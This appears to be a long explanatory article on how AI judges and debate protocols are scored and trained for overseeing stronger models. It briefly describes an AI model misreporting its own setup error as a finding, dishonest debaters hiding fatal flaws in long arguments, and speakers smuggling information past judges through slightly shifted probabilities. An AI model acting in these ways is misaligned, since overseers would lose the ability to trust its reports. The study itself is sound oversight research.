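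Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three judges label them all.

| Judge | Wrong programs caught | Right programs rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Careful | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 85% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Strict | 19 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 71% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

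The careful judge's accuracy is only five points higher than that of a judge who never reads the programs, and the strict judge's is nine points lower. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) calls this the accuracy paradox.

### Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation

The F1 score measures how well a judge handles one label, by combining precision and recall:

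F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. For the label "wrong", 15 of the careful judge's 25 rejections are correct, so precision is 60%. The judge rejected 15 of the 20 wrong programs, so recall is 75% and F1 is 0.67. The same calculation for the label "right" gives 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, here 0.78.

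Averaging matters because F1 for "right" has much the same weakness as accuracy. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 on it, almost as high as the careful judge, but scores 0 on F1 for "wrong", which brings the average down to 0.44. A judge therefore has to do reasonably well on both labels to get a high macro-F1, however rare one of them is.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends it for lopsided data because it uses all four kinds of outcome:

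MCC = (right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(right × wrong × accepted × rejected)

For the careful judge, this is (70 × 15 − 5 × 10) / √(80 × 20 × 75 × 25), or 0.58. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels gets about 0. If a judge accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is usually counted as 0.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites the formula in a way that shows what it rewards. In the notation of signal detection, where *H* is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones,

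MCC = (*H* − *F*) × √(right × wrong / (accepted × rejected))

The first factor measures how well the judge separates right outputs from wrong ones. The second is larger when the judge's verdicts are lopsided, so if two judges have the same *H* − *F*, the one who accepts or rejects nearly everything gets the higher score. An overseer has no obvious reason to want that.

The same paper argues for expected cost instead, which means weighting each kind of mistake by how bad it is and adding up the results. If a false acceptance is *c* times as bad as rejecting a right program, the careful judge's mistakes add up to 5*c* + 10 and the strict judge's to *c* + 28. The strict judge is better whenever *c* is above 4.5. For a program that controls a bank's payments, *c* is surely higher than that, even though the careful judge scores higher on both macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation. The experimenter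 has to choose *c*, which is uncomfortable, but the other measures also imply an unstated trade-off between the two mistakes.

Macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation also depend on how often the overseen model is right. In the next table, the careful judge always accepts 87.5% of right programs and 25% of wrong ones, and only the share of right programs changes.

| Share of programs that are right | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
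|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 0.65 | 0.38 |

As the model improves, the judge appears to get worse. The drop is more than an artifact, because most of the judge's rejections are mistakes once 95% of the programs are right. But it also means that macro-F1 gains, such as those Elasky and colleagues found for debate, aren't directly comparable between tasks where the model fails at different rates. Reporting *H* and *F* separately avoids this problem and lets readers decide how much each kind of error matters.

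### Matching a response to a reference answer

All of these measures need labels. A test suite can supply them for programs. For short free-form answers, experimenters can use answer matching, in which a language model receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and decides whether the response means the same thing as the reference.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest problems in MATH, where a rule-based program can tell whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. They had several graders mark the responses of Qwen2.5-7B and compared the marks with the program's. Their measure was Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

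π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each label appears in the two sets of marks combined. The careful judge of the 100 programs would have a π of 0.57, and the judge who accepts everything would have −0.11.

| How Qwen2.5-7B's work was graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
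| Matching by a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

The low figure for multiple choice compares whether the model picked the right option with whether it could write a right answer. Choosing is easier, partly because the options can give the answer away. Comparing DeepSeek V3 with and without the reference is more informative for oversight. Its agreement was nearly perfect with the reference but 0.72 without it, and even a model hundreds of times smaller scored well above 0.72 when it had a reference.

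An overseer is in the same position as DeepSeek V3 without the reference, because nobody has written down the right answer. Answer matching therefore can't replace the judge, but it lets an experimenter drop the answer options and still score the judge. The stronger model writes a free-form answer, the judge accepts or rejects it without seeing the reference, and a matcher with the reference determines whether the judge was right.

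Chandak and colleagues say that matching has become good enough only with recent models. They graded responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond by hand and found that recent models used as matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

But matching needs a reference and a question with roughly one right answer. If the task is to name a divisor of 8,633 and the reference is 89, a matcher that follows its instructions will reject 97, which is also right. Listing all acceptable answers fixes this when the list is short, but not when the task is to give any network of points and lines that contains a loop. Chandak and colleagues use a similar example to show that matching can be harder than checking, because finding a loop is easy but telling whether two large networks have the same structure is hard. Even a network that doesn't match may still be a correct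 answer. Plans have the same problem, since the clinic could move its records safely in many ways that look nothing like a reference plan.

### Three ways to give partial credit

Essays and plans are also rarely entirely right or wrong. To score a judge on such work, experimenters usually have experts mark it first, in one of three forms.

| What the experts record | What the judge must produce | How a mistake counts |
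|---|---|---|
| A rubric: whether the work meets each of several weighted criteria | A verdict on each criterion | The judge loses the weight of that criterion |
| A grade, such as 7 out of 10 | A grade on the same scale | By the distance between the grades, or its square |
| A list of flaws, each with a severity | A list of flaws | A missed flaw costs more if it is severe, and an invented one lowers precision |

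Rubrics can also make the judge's job easier, but here they are used only to score the judge. They give the most detailed record of where the judge went wrong. However, the experimenter must decide in advance what matters, and a flaw that no criterion covers won't affect the score.

Grades take the least work for experts to provide, but they leave out the reasons. A judge and an expert may both give an essay 7 out of 10 after taking off three points for different things. The judge's score also depends on how the difference between grades is measured. Mean squared error, which averages the squares of the differences, counts one five-point miss as heavily as 25 one-point misses. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses the same squares but adjusts for chance, so a judge who gives every essay the same grade scores 0.

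Scoring the judge against an expert's list of flaws comes closest to measuring what an overseer wants to know. But someone has to decide whether the judge's "the schedule is too tight" is the same flaw as the expert's "copying takes 80 hours", and if the expert missed a flaw, the judge loses points for finding it.

Even with carefully written criteria, current AI judges can do worse than a baseline that gives fixed grades without reading the text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges on 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion that people had already graded. On one set of chatbot replies, the fixed grades matched the human ones 60.0% of the time, while grades from three fast, low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek matched 39.2%, 54.6% and 46.8% of the time. The kappa for fixed grades would be 0, so the models' grades did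 carry information that exact agreement doesn't measure.

Part of the problem was that the models graded too harshly. On six of the seven sets with graded criteria, all three gave lower grades on average than the human graders did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten conventions among the human graders could explain this. A judge who is always one point too harsh may rank every essay correctly and still get every grade wrong, just as a judge who can tell good work from bad can give wrong verdicts if the threshold is badly placed.

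The judges also agreed with each other more than with people on all seven sets. When Jev, a decision model, was most confident in a wrong verdict, the three models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Scoring a judge against another model's grades saves money, but it will probably overestimate the judge's accuracy because mistakes the two share will count as correct answers.

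### One wrong premise

Suppose a town asks for an essay on whether new streetlights would pay for themselves within ten years. The writer concludes that they would, based on four premises: the town has 1,000 lights, a new one costs $300, it saves $60 of electricity a year, and it lasts at least 15 years. The saving is actually $40 a year, so a light pays for itself in seven and a half years rather than five, but the conclusion is still right.

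The experts use a ten-point rubric, with six points for the conclusion and one for each of the four premises. They give the essay 9 because one premise is wrong. One judge, Ana, doesn't notice the wrong premise and gives the essay 10. Another judge, Ben, notices it, wrongly concludes that the lights won't pay for themselves in time, and gives the essay 3.

| Scoring rule | Ana | Ben | Better judge |
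|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the experts' grade | 1 point | 6 points | Ana |
| Agreement on criteria, by weight | 90% | 40% | Ana |
| Agreement on criteria, unweighted | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Tie |
| F1 on flaws found | 0 | 0.67 | Ben |

Ben lists one real flaw and one invented one, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Ana lists no flaws. An experimenter could reasonably use any of these rules.

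Ana's grade serves the town better if it only wants to know whether to buy the lights. But if the town also plans to put the savings in next year's budget, it will be $20,000 short, and only Ben has warned it. Ana's success also depended on luck. If the true saving had been $25, the lights would have taken 12 years to pay for themselves, and Ana would presumably still have given the essay 10, because nothing suggests that anyone checked the figure.

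The choice of rule can also decide whether debate seems to work. A critic who points out the wrong premise might lead a judge like Ana to grade as Ben does. An experimenter who measures flaws found would then report that debate helped, while one who measures the distance between grades would report that it did harm. Experimenters would do better to choose the rule before seeing the results, and to include essays in which the wrong premise does overturn the conclusion. On those essays, Ben would score higher than Ana under every rule in the table.

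### Grading students' solutions

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested partial-credit grading on work by real people. They converted 224 handwritten solutions to 14 high-school exam problems into text and had experts score each one step by step. Four AI judges then graded the same solutions. For comparison, the experts and judges did the same for 224 solutions that language models had written while playing the part of a student.

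| Grader | Students: same score as the experts | Students: off by two points or more | Models: same score as the experts | Models: off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |
| A second person (50 solutions) | 82.0% | 0% | – | – |

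On students' work, the best judge had a mean squared error of 2.67, or a typical error of about 1.6 points. The second person had a mean squared error of 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4 points. A substantial step in the solution is usually worth two points. Since two people using the same rubric agreed so closely, vague marking rules can't explain much of the judges' error.

The judges were given a reference solution and the marking scheme. On MATH, a reference was enough for a tiny model to grade final answers almost perfectly. A reference helps much less when the judge has to decide how much credit an unusual, partly correct argument deserves. Models newer than these four may well do better, but the contrast between the two tasks is large.

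Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points. In 26, the judge misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving credit for correct follow-through after a miscalculation when the student hadn't done the later steps. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. In the other 18, it erred because of unusual layout or skipped steps. This judge tended to be generous, while those Rao and Callison-Burch tested were mostly harsh, so an experimenter can't correct for both with a single adjustment.

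All four judges did better on solutions written by models than on those written by students. Mao and colleagues found that students' errors were more varied than the models' errors, which fell into a few predictable patterns. Changing the surface style didn't close the gap. The mix of scores could still explain some of the gap. For example, agreeing with the experts would have been easier if more of the models' solutions deserved full marks.

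The results on model-written work are more relevant to oversight, since that is what the judge will be reading. They may be too optimistic if the overseen model is much stronger than the judge, because its mistakes could then be as unfamiliar to the judge as students' mistakes are. Which judge looked best also depended on the collection, with Qwen 3.5 Plus slightly ahead on students' work and Gemini 3 Pro clearly ahead on models' work.

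### Grading real work by hand

The research group Epoch AI has people grade models on tasks that its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help.

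In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a rubric that reflects what Epoch expects of employees, and scored each model by the share of rubric items it met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

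One of the failures shows how little a count of items may reveal. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. The report could still have met every item on clarity, format and analysis, even though its main result came from a setup mistake.

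If a correct verdict is one that matches "accept" or "reject" by Epoch's standard, a judge could also have gotten a perfect score in October by rejecting everything without reading it. Scoring the judge on each rubric item avoids this problem, but it is a weaker test of whether the judge knows which items make the work unusable.

In November, Hong and colleagues (2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of the two leaders, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard, including the two that top the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, so a top score doesn't necessarily mean a model can do work that a person has to assess. Similarly, a judge who does well on checkable tasks may be worse at grading open-ended work than those results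 suggest.

Earlier research that Rao and Callison-Burch cite found that AI judges also tend to favor their own output. Most two-answer experiments would not detect this bias. In QuALITY, for instance, a person wrote both the right answer and the distractor, so neither is the judge's own output. An overseer grading essays or plans written by a copy of itself, or perhaps by a closely related model, could show this bias on every rubric item and rate the model's plan above a better one written by a person.

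## Turning open-ended work into choices or yes/no claims

Epoch's graders could mark open-ended work because they knew the job and read everything. An overseer with less time or expertise can try to break an essay or plan into smaller questions, so that judging it is more like a fixed-option task. The table applies four ways of doing this to the clinic's plan for moving its records.

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | What gets lost |
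|---|---|---|---|
| Compare candidates | Several plans for the same move | Which plan is best | Whether the best plan is good enough |
| Ask for one verdict | One plan | Whether it is correct | Which parts are wrong and how much they matter |
| Split into claims | Statements such as "copying takes eight hours" | Whether each statement is true | How the statements fit together |
| Use a checklist | One plan and a list of requirements | Whether the plan meets each requirement | Anything missing from the list |

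### Comparing several candidates

A model can write 16 plans almost as easily as one. In a knockout tournament, the judge then needs 15 comparisons to find a winner, while comparing every pair takes 120. But a single mistake can eliminate the best plan, which has to win four times in a row. GPT-5's accuracy in Landesberg's direct comparisons was about 81%. If a judge is that accurate and its mistakes are independent, the best plan wins the tournament 43% of the time. At 66%, GPT-5's accuracy on close pairs, that falls to 19%. Picking a plan at random would find the best one 6% of the time.

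Scoring each candidate separately is simpler, but it can work badly even when the scores look reasonable. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, yet the top-scoring answer was the best one only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Choosing by score captured 21% of the improvement a perfect judge would have made over random choice. Much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall.

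Even a perfect tournament can't pick a good plan if every candidate is bad. Suppose a model writes eight plans for each task, and each plan has a 40% chance of being workable. If failures are independent, all eight plans will fail on only 1.7% of tasks. But if the model always fails on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is still 40%, and all eight plans will fail on about half of the tasks. Writing more plans won't help on the tasks where the model always fails.

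The judge may also miss the same error in every candidate. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, describe a case, found by Dang and colleagues, where an AI grader missed the same basic mistake in a whole family of proofs. But they also cite Zhao and colleagues' finding that a larger pool is more likely to include a proof the verifier can follow easily. A larger pool is also more likely to include a wrong answer that the judge happens to prefer, so adding candidates could help or hurt.

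### Asking whether one output is correct

Asking "is it correct?" gives the experimenter a yes/no verdict to score, but someone has to decide how much can be wrong before the answer is no. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict standard for mathematical proofs. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for 80 recent competition problems. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake, and one wrong step made the whole solution wrong. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions.

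A single verdict doesn't distinguish a solution with one gap from a solution with nothing right in it, or show whether the judge knows what is wrong. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 90% when Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as rejected if the model marked any step wrong, but 71% when they asked it to name the first wrong step. Weaker verifiers approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones should do better.

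A judge's verdict on a single output can also conflict with the choices it makes when comparing outputs. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) list this among the basic problems with current AI judges. An overseer therefore can't assume that a plan that wins a tournament would also pass if the judge evaluated it on its own.

### Splitting an output into claims

The overseer can instead break the output into claims that are each easy to judge. But even if each verdict is reliable, the full set of verdicts may not be. A judge who is right about each claim 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will judge 20 claims all correctly only 36% of the time:

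0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

False alarms add up, as they do when a judge checks a proof step by step. If a judge mistakes 5% of true claims for false ones and rejects any output that seems to contain a false claim, the judge will reject 64% of sound outputs with 20 claims. To judge all 20 claims correctly 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right about each one 99.7% of the time. Both figures assume that errors on different claims are independent.

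How much the judge's mistakes matter depends on how the claims support the conclusion. One false step can invalidate a proof. But suppose each of the 20 claims says that a particular study supports a drug, and 14 of them are true. If the question is whether most of the studies support the drug, the same judge, who is right about each claim 95% of the time, will answer correctly 99.7% of the time, because a few mistakes can't overturn the majority and some cancel out.

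This works only if the mistakes are mostly independent. If all 20 studies use a statistic that the judge misunderstands, the judge may get them all wrong in the same direction. Plans often contain both kinds of claim. If a few of the clinic's records take unusually long to copy, quicker ones will probably offset the delay, but if the estimate of the average copying speed is wrong by a factor of ten, the plan fails.

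### Checking a proof in parts

Barkallah and colleagues tested a way of splitting proofs that keeps track of how the parts depend on each other. It has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, and names any other modules it relies on.
2. The same model checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct.
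3. Another call to the model reads all the reported errors, discards trivial ones and gives a verdict.
4. The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

In one proof, an early result showed that a set couldn't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the error because the module put the earlier result next to the step where it was misapplied.

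On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both this method and an ordinary reading of the whole proof found about 90% of the wrong steps. The modules' advantage was in precision, with 28% fewer false flags per proof. When Barkallah and colleagues scored only the verdict on each whole proof, the modules gave much better recall, but their precision wasn't consistently higher. The harder tests used research mathematics:

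| Test | Splitting into modules | Reading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| 16 recent research proofs with 24 known errors, one run | 66% recall, 77% precision | 54% recall, 76% precision |
| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, eight runs | Missed roughly 40% of the errors | Also missed roughly 40%, but somewhat more |

The first comparison amounts to about three more errors found, which is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the results on the other two collections. Splitting a proof into its original steps and grading each one separately did worse than the full method, which suggests that stating the premises matters as much as making the pieces small.

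Rewriting can introduce errors. If the model repairs a gap in the proof without flagging it, the checker will approve an argument the author never made. Barkallah and colleagues added an optional step in which a model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences. An essay or plan would be harder to rewrite faithfully because its author usually leaves more premises unstated.

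### Arguing down to one claim

Debate can spare the judge from evaluating every claim. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two speakers narrow their dispute until it depends on one statement that the judge can check. In their example about where someone should go on vacation, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare the beaches or the weather, because the speakers have in effect agreed that the answer depends on the passport.

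In one of their mathematical examples of the procedure, the speakers dispute how many prime numbers there are in a range. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven from 0 to 15, when there are six. At each turn she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob disputes |
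|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 isn't prime, and Bob wins. Four rounds are enough for 16 numbers, and 20 for a million. Irving and colleagues suggest treating long outputs in a similar way. The speakers would propose, say, a 100-page report and reveal only the passages they disagree about.

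They also proved that, with perfect speakers, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle a very large class of problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. In the proof, the speakers have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always work out which half is wrong, but real speakers may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### When nobody can find the flaw

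Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so both speakers can know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. The dishonest speaker claims that it is, and splits the claim in two: it has no prime factors below some number *X*, and none above *X*. The honest speaker knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without learning something about the factors. The dishonest speaker can keep splitting the range, and the honest speaker still won't know where to object.

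Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest speaker picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They assert it, then repeat. Eventually they either are defending something true or have collected enough useful false claims to support the wrong answer, without knowing which claims are false.

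If such an argument has 1,024 steps and one is false, checking 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time. An opponent who has to guess each time which half to dispute will reach the false step in one debate out of 1,024. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be as long. In the honest physics arguments, the speakers had written out about 30 claims before expanding half of the argument. Their largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest speaker.

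Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on this kind of debate only when an argument is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it takes many flaws to make it wrong. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument for it into a few claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the claims. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and splits that claim in turn. The process repeats until a person can judge one of the claims directly.

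Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, one of them is false, and neither speaker knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while also saying that they can't all be true, so the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times out of ten. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so with direct checking she would average

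0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Alice can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate either. Her initial reward is also larger when Bob considers her answer likely, so she does better in training by giving answers she can support. In later rounds, she can win points by showing that Bob's new probabilities are inconsistent with his earlier ones.

The guarantee assumes that an honest prover can answer every claim in her own argument and that people judge the final claims correctly. Each step must also have only a few claims, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false claims, and the bound on its computation grows at least eightfold with each claim added.

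The argument must also be stable, which means that small errors about the claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, stability requires that

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

Here *ρ* measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its claims. If an argument relies on the majority result across studies, and two-thirds of the studies favor a drug, *ρ* is 4. A 5% chance of error in each study then creates at most a 20% chance that the majority changes, even if the errors are related. A proof that needs all 20 of its claims has a *ρ* of 20. With the same 5% chance of error in each claim, its conclusion could change every time, because exactly one claim could be wrong each time. Sensitive arguments also slow training. With three levels of claims, the number of debates needed before training shows a useful signal grows roughly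 as *ρ*³, which is 64 when *ρ* is 4 and 8,000 when *ρ* is 20.

If an honest prover has only an unstable argument for a true answer, the procedure may reject it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because unstable arguments for false answers look the same as unstable arguments for true ones, and they suggest that a proof checker could handle the mathematical claims. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in their original definition of stability. On average, training should lead the prover to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge may still be wrong about a particular debate.

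Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models this way on QuALITY questions, using versions of Llama with one to eight billion parameters, but the training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the provers barely changed, and their smaller claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. A larger model stood in for the human judge, and its verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives the theory assumes and what models learn in training. They also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes, but argue that model size doesn't fully explain the failure. They didn't test whether the procedure handles hidden flaws.

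Even a well-trained prover might struggle with plans. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that people may know some truths only from having seen many examples, and that research taste and plans may be hard to defend step by step. An experienced administrator might correctly sense that the clinic's staff won't follow a complicated plan, without having an argument that splits neatly into claims.

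### Judging against a checklist

A checklist splits the standard, rather than the output, into yes/no questions. The clinic could ask whether a plan includes a backup, leaves time to return to the old system, and names someone to decide whether to return. The same list works for any plan, so the model being judged doesn't choose the questions.

But an AI judge may apply a requirement differently when it appears in a long list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The judges assessed each rule separately, then all 57 in one response. Results differed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and the judges were almost always more lenient with the full list.

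In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. With only a rule against regulated advice to check, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation, but it found no violations when it saw all 57 rules. In another conversation, which Liao and colleagues describe on the project's website, a chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B flagged this as breaking the rule against encouraging illegal behavior only when it judged that rule alone.

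The judges' reading of the individual rules changed, so the problem wasn't simply a failure to add up their verdicts. When they had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the individual ones. The change affected rules about style, such as being concise, but also some of the most important rules, including one about preventing imminent harm.

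The study also measured how often a judge's overall verdict conflicted with its separate ones, counting any separate violation as a violation of the whole list. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Mistakes in the separate verdicts could explain some of that increase. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it will report at least one violation in 44% of harmless conversations when it checks 57 rules separately. The study had no answer key, so its results show that the judges were inconsistent, but not that they were too lenient.

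Requiring a verdict on every rule made three of the judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better for Gemma-4-31B, reducing its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Liao and colleagues trained it to give the same verdicts when judging the whole list as it gave when judging each rule separately, and say that training in the opposite direction would have been equally valid. They also had a model rewrite the rules to be clearer, including about which rules take priority. Two rewritten lists removed the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and introduced a new one in 4%.

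Judging each rule separately avoids the effect of the longer list, but it doesn't make the rules clear. In *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, AI judges disagreed about 20 of 56 rules in more than half of the conversations tested. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that AI judges apply grading criteria differently when the prompt is worded differently. A list of yes/no questions can therefore look more objective than it is.

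### What the smaller questions miss

A plan can fail even if every claim in it is true. Suppose the clinic's staff finish checking the sample at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and returning to the old system takes 20 hours. A judge could correctly approve each of these claims separately. But the clinic opens at 8 a.m. on Monday, 14 hours after the check ends, so if the staff find a problem at the end of the check, they can't return to the old system before opening. The judge will catch this only if someone adds a claim or requirement that connects the two times.

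Omissions pose a similar problem. If a plan's author forgot to include a backup, splitting the plan into claims won't produce a claim about one. A checklist can cover backups only if its writer thought of them. Comparing plans helps if another candidate includes a backup, and a critic can point out that one is missing, but both depend on a model coming up with something the author didn't.

The claims may also be true but irrelevant. A proof can be correct in every module and still prove the wrong theorem. In their test on recent research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues therefore first checked that each proof addressed the assigned problem. This check is fairly easy when the problem is an exact mathematical statement, but it is harder to tell whether an essay answers the question the reader needed answered.

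Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest speakers could use true claims to suggest a false conclusion. An honest opponent who had to dispute one of the claims had nothing to object to. They solved this by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer, but this means the judge must again assess the argument as a whole.

Whoever writes the claims also influences what the judge learns. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a speaker can often reach the correct verdict in many ways, and can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They analyze a form of debate in which a speaker reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. By shifting each report slightly, the speaker can pass on information about an unrelated matter and still win, and the amount of information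 can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for errors that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy, but it wouldn't stop a speaker from winning an honest debate about the clinic's schedule with true claims that also favor a particular software company.

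## What happened when debate was trained on free-form answers

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most of the experiments described so far used it only to help a judge assess finished answers. Training is a harder test because the speakers get better at whatever wins, whether that is finding flaws or fooling the judge. The main question is then whether the model ends up writing better answers, though better verdicts are also useful.

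### Training with two answers

Debate training first succeeded on a task with fixed answer options. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate two-answer QuALITY questions, hiding the story from the judge as Khan and colleagues had done. The model debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, the debate continued separately from each, and training favored the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The rewards didn't depend on which answer was right. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant arguing unopposed 72% of the time.

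During this training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on a test set of 433 questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters learned to quote more of the story, while consultants seem to have learned to quote less and repeat themselves.

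Arnesen and colleagues also tested where debate's advantage came from by comparing it with one and two independent consultants.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, but two consultants who never replied to each other beat a single consultant by seven. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were as useful to the judge as two-round debates. Most of the gain therefore came from hearing a case for each answer. When a judge is shown a single plan, there is no second answer to argue for, so a critic can help only by finding flaws, and in this experiment the speakers' replies added about two points at most. Larger models may well be better at refutation than this one was.

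### Training a proposer and a critic

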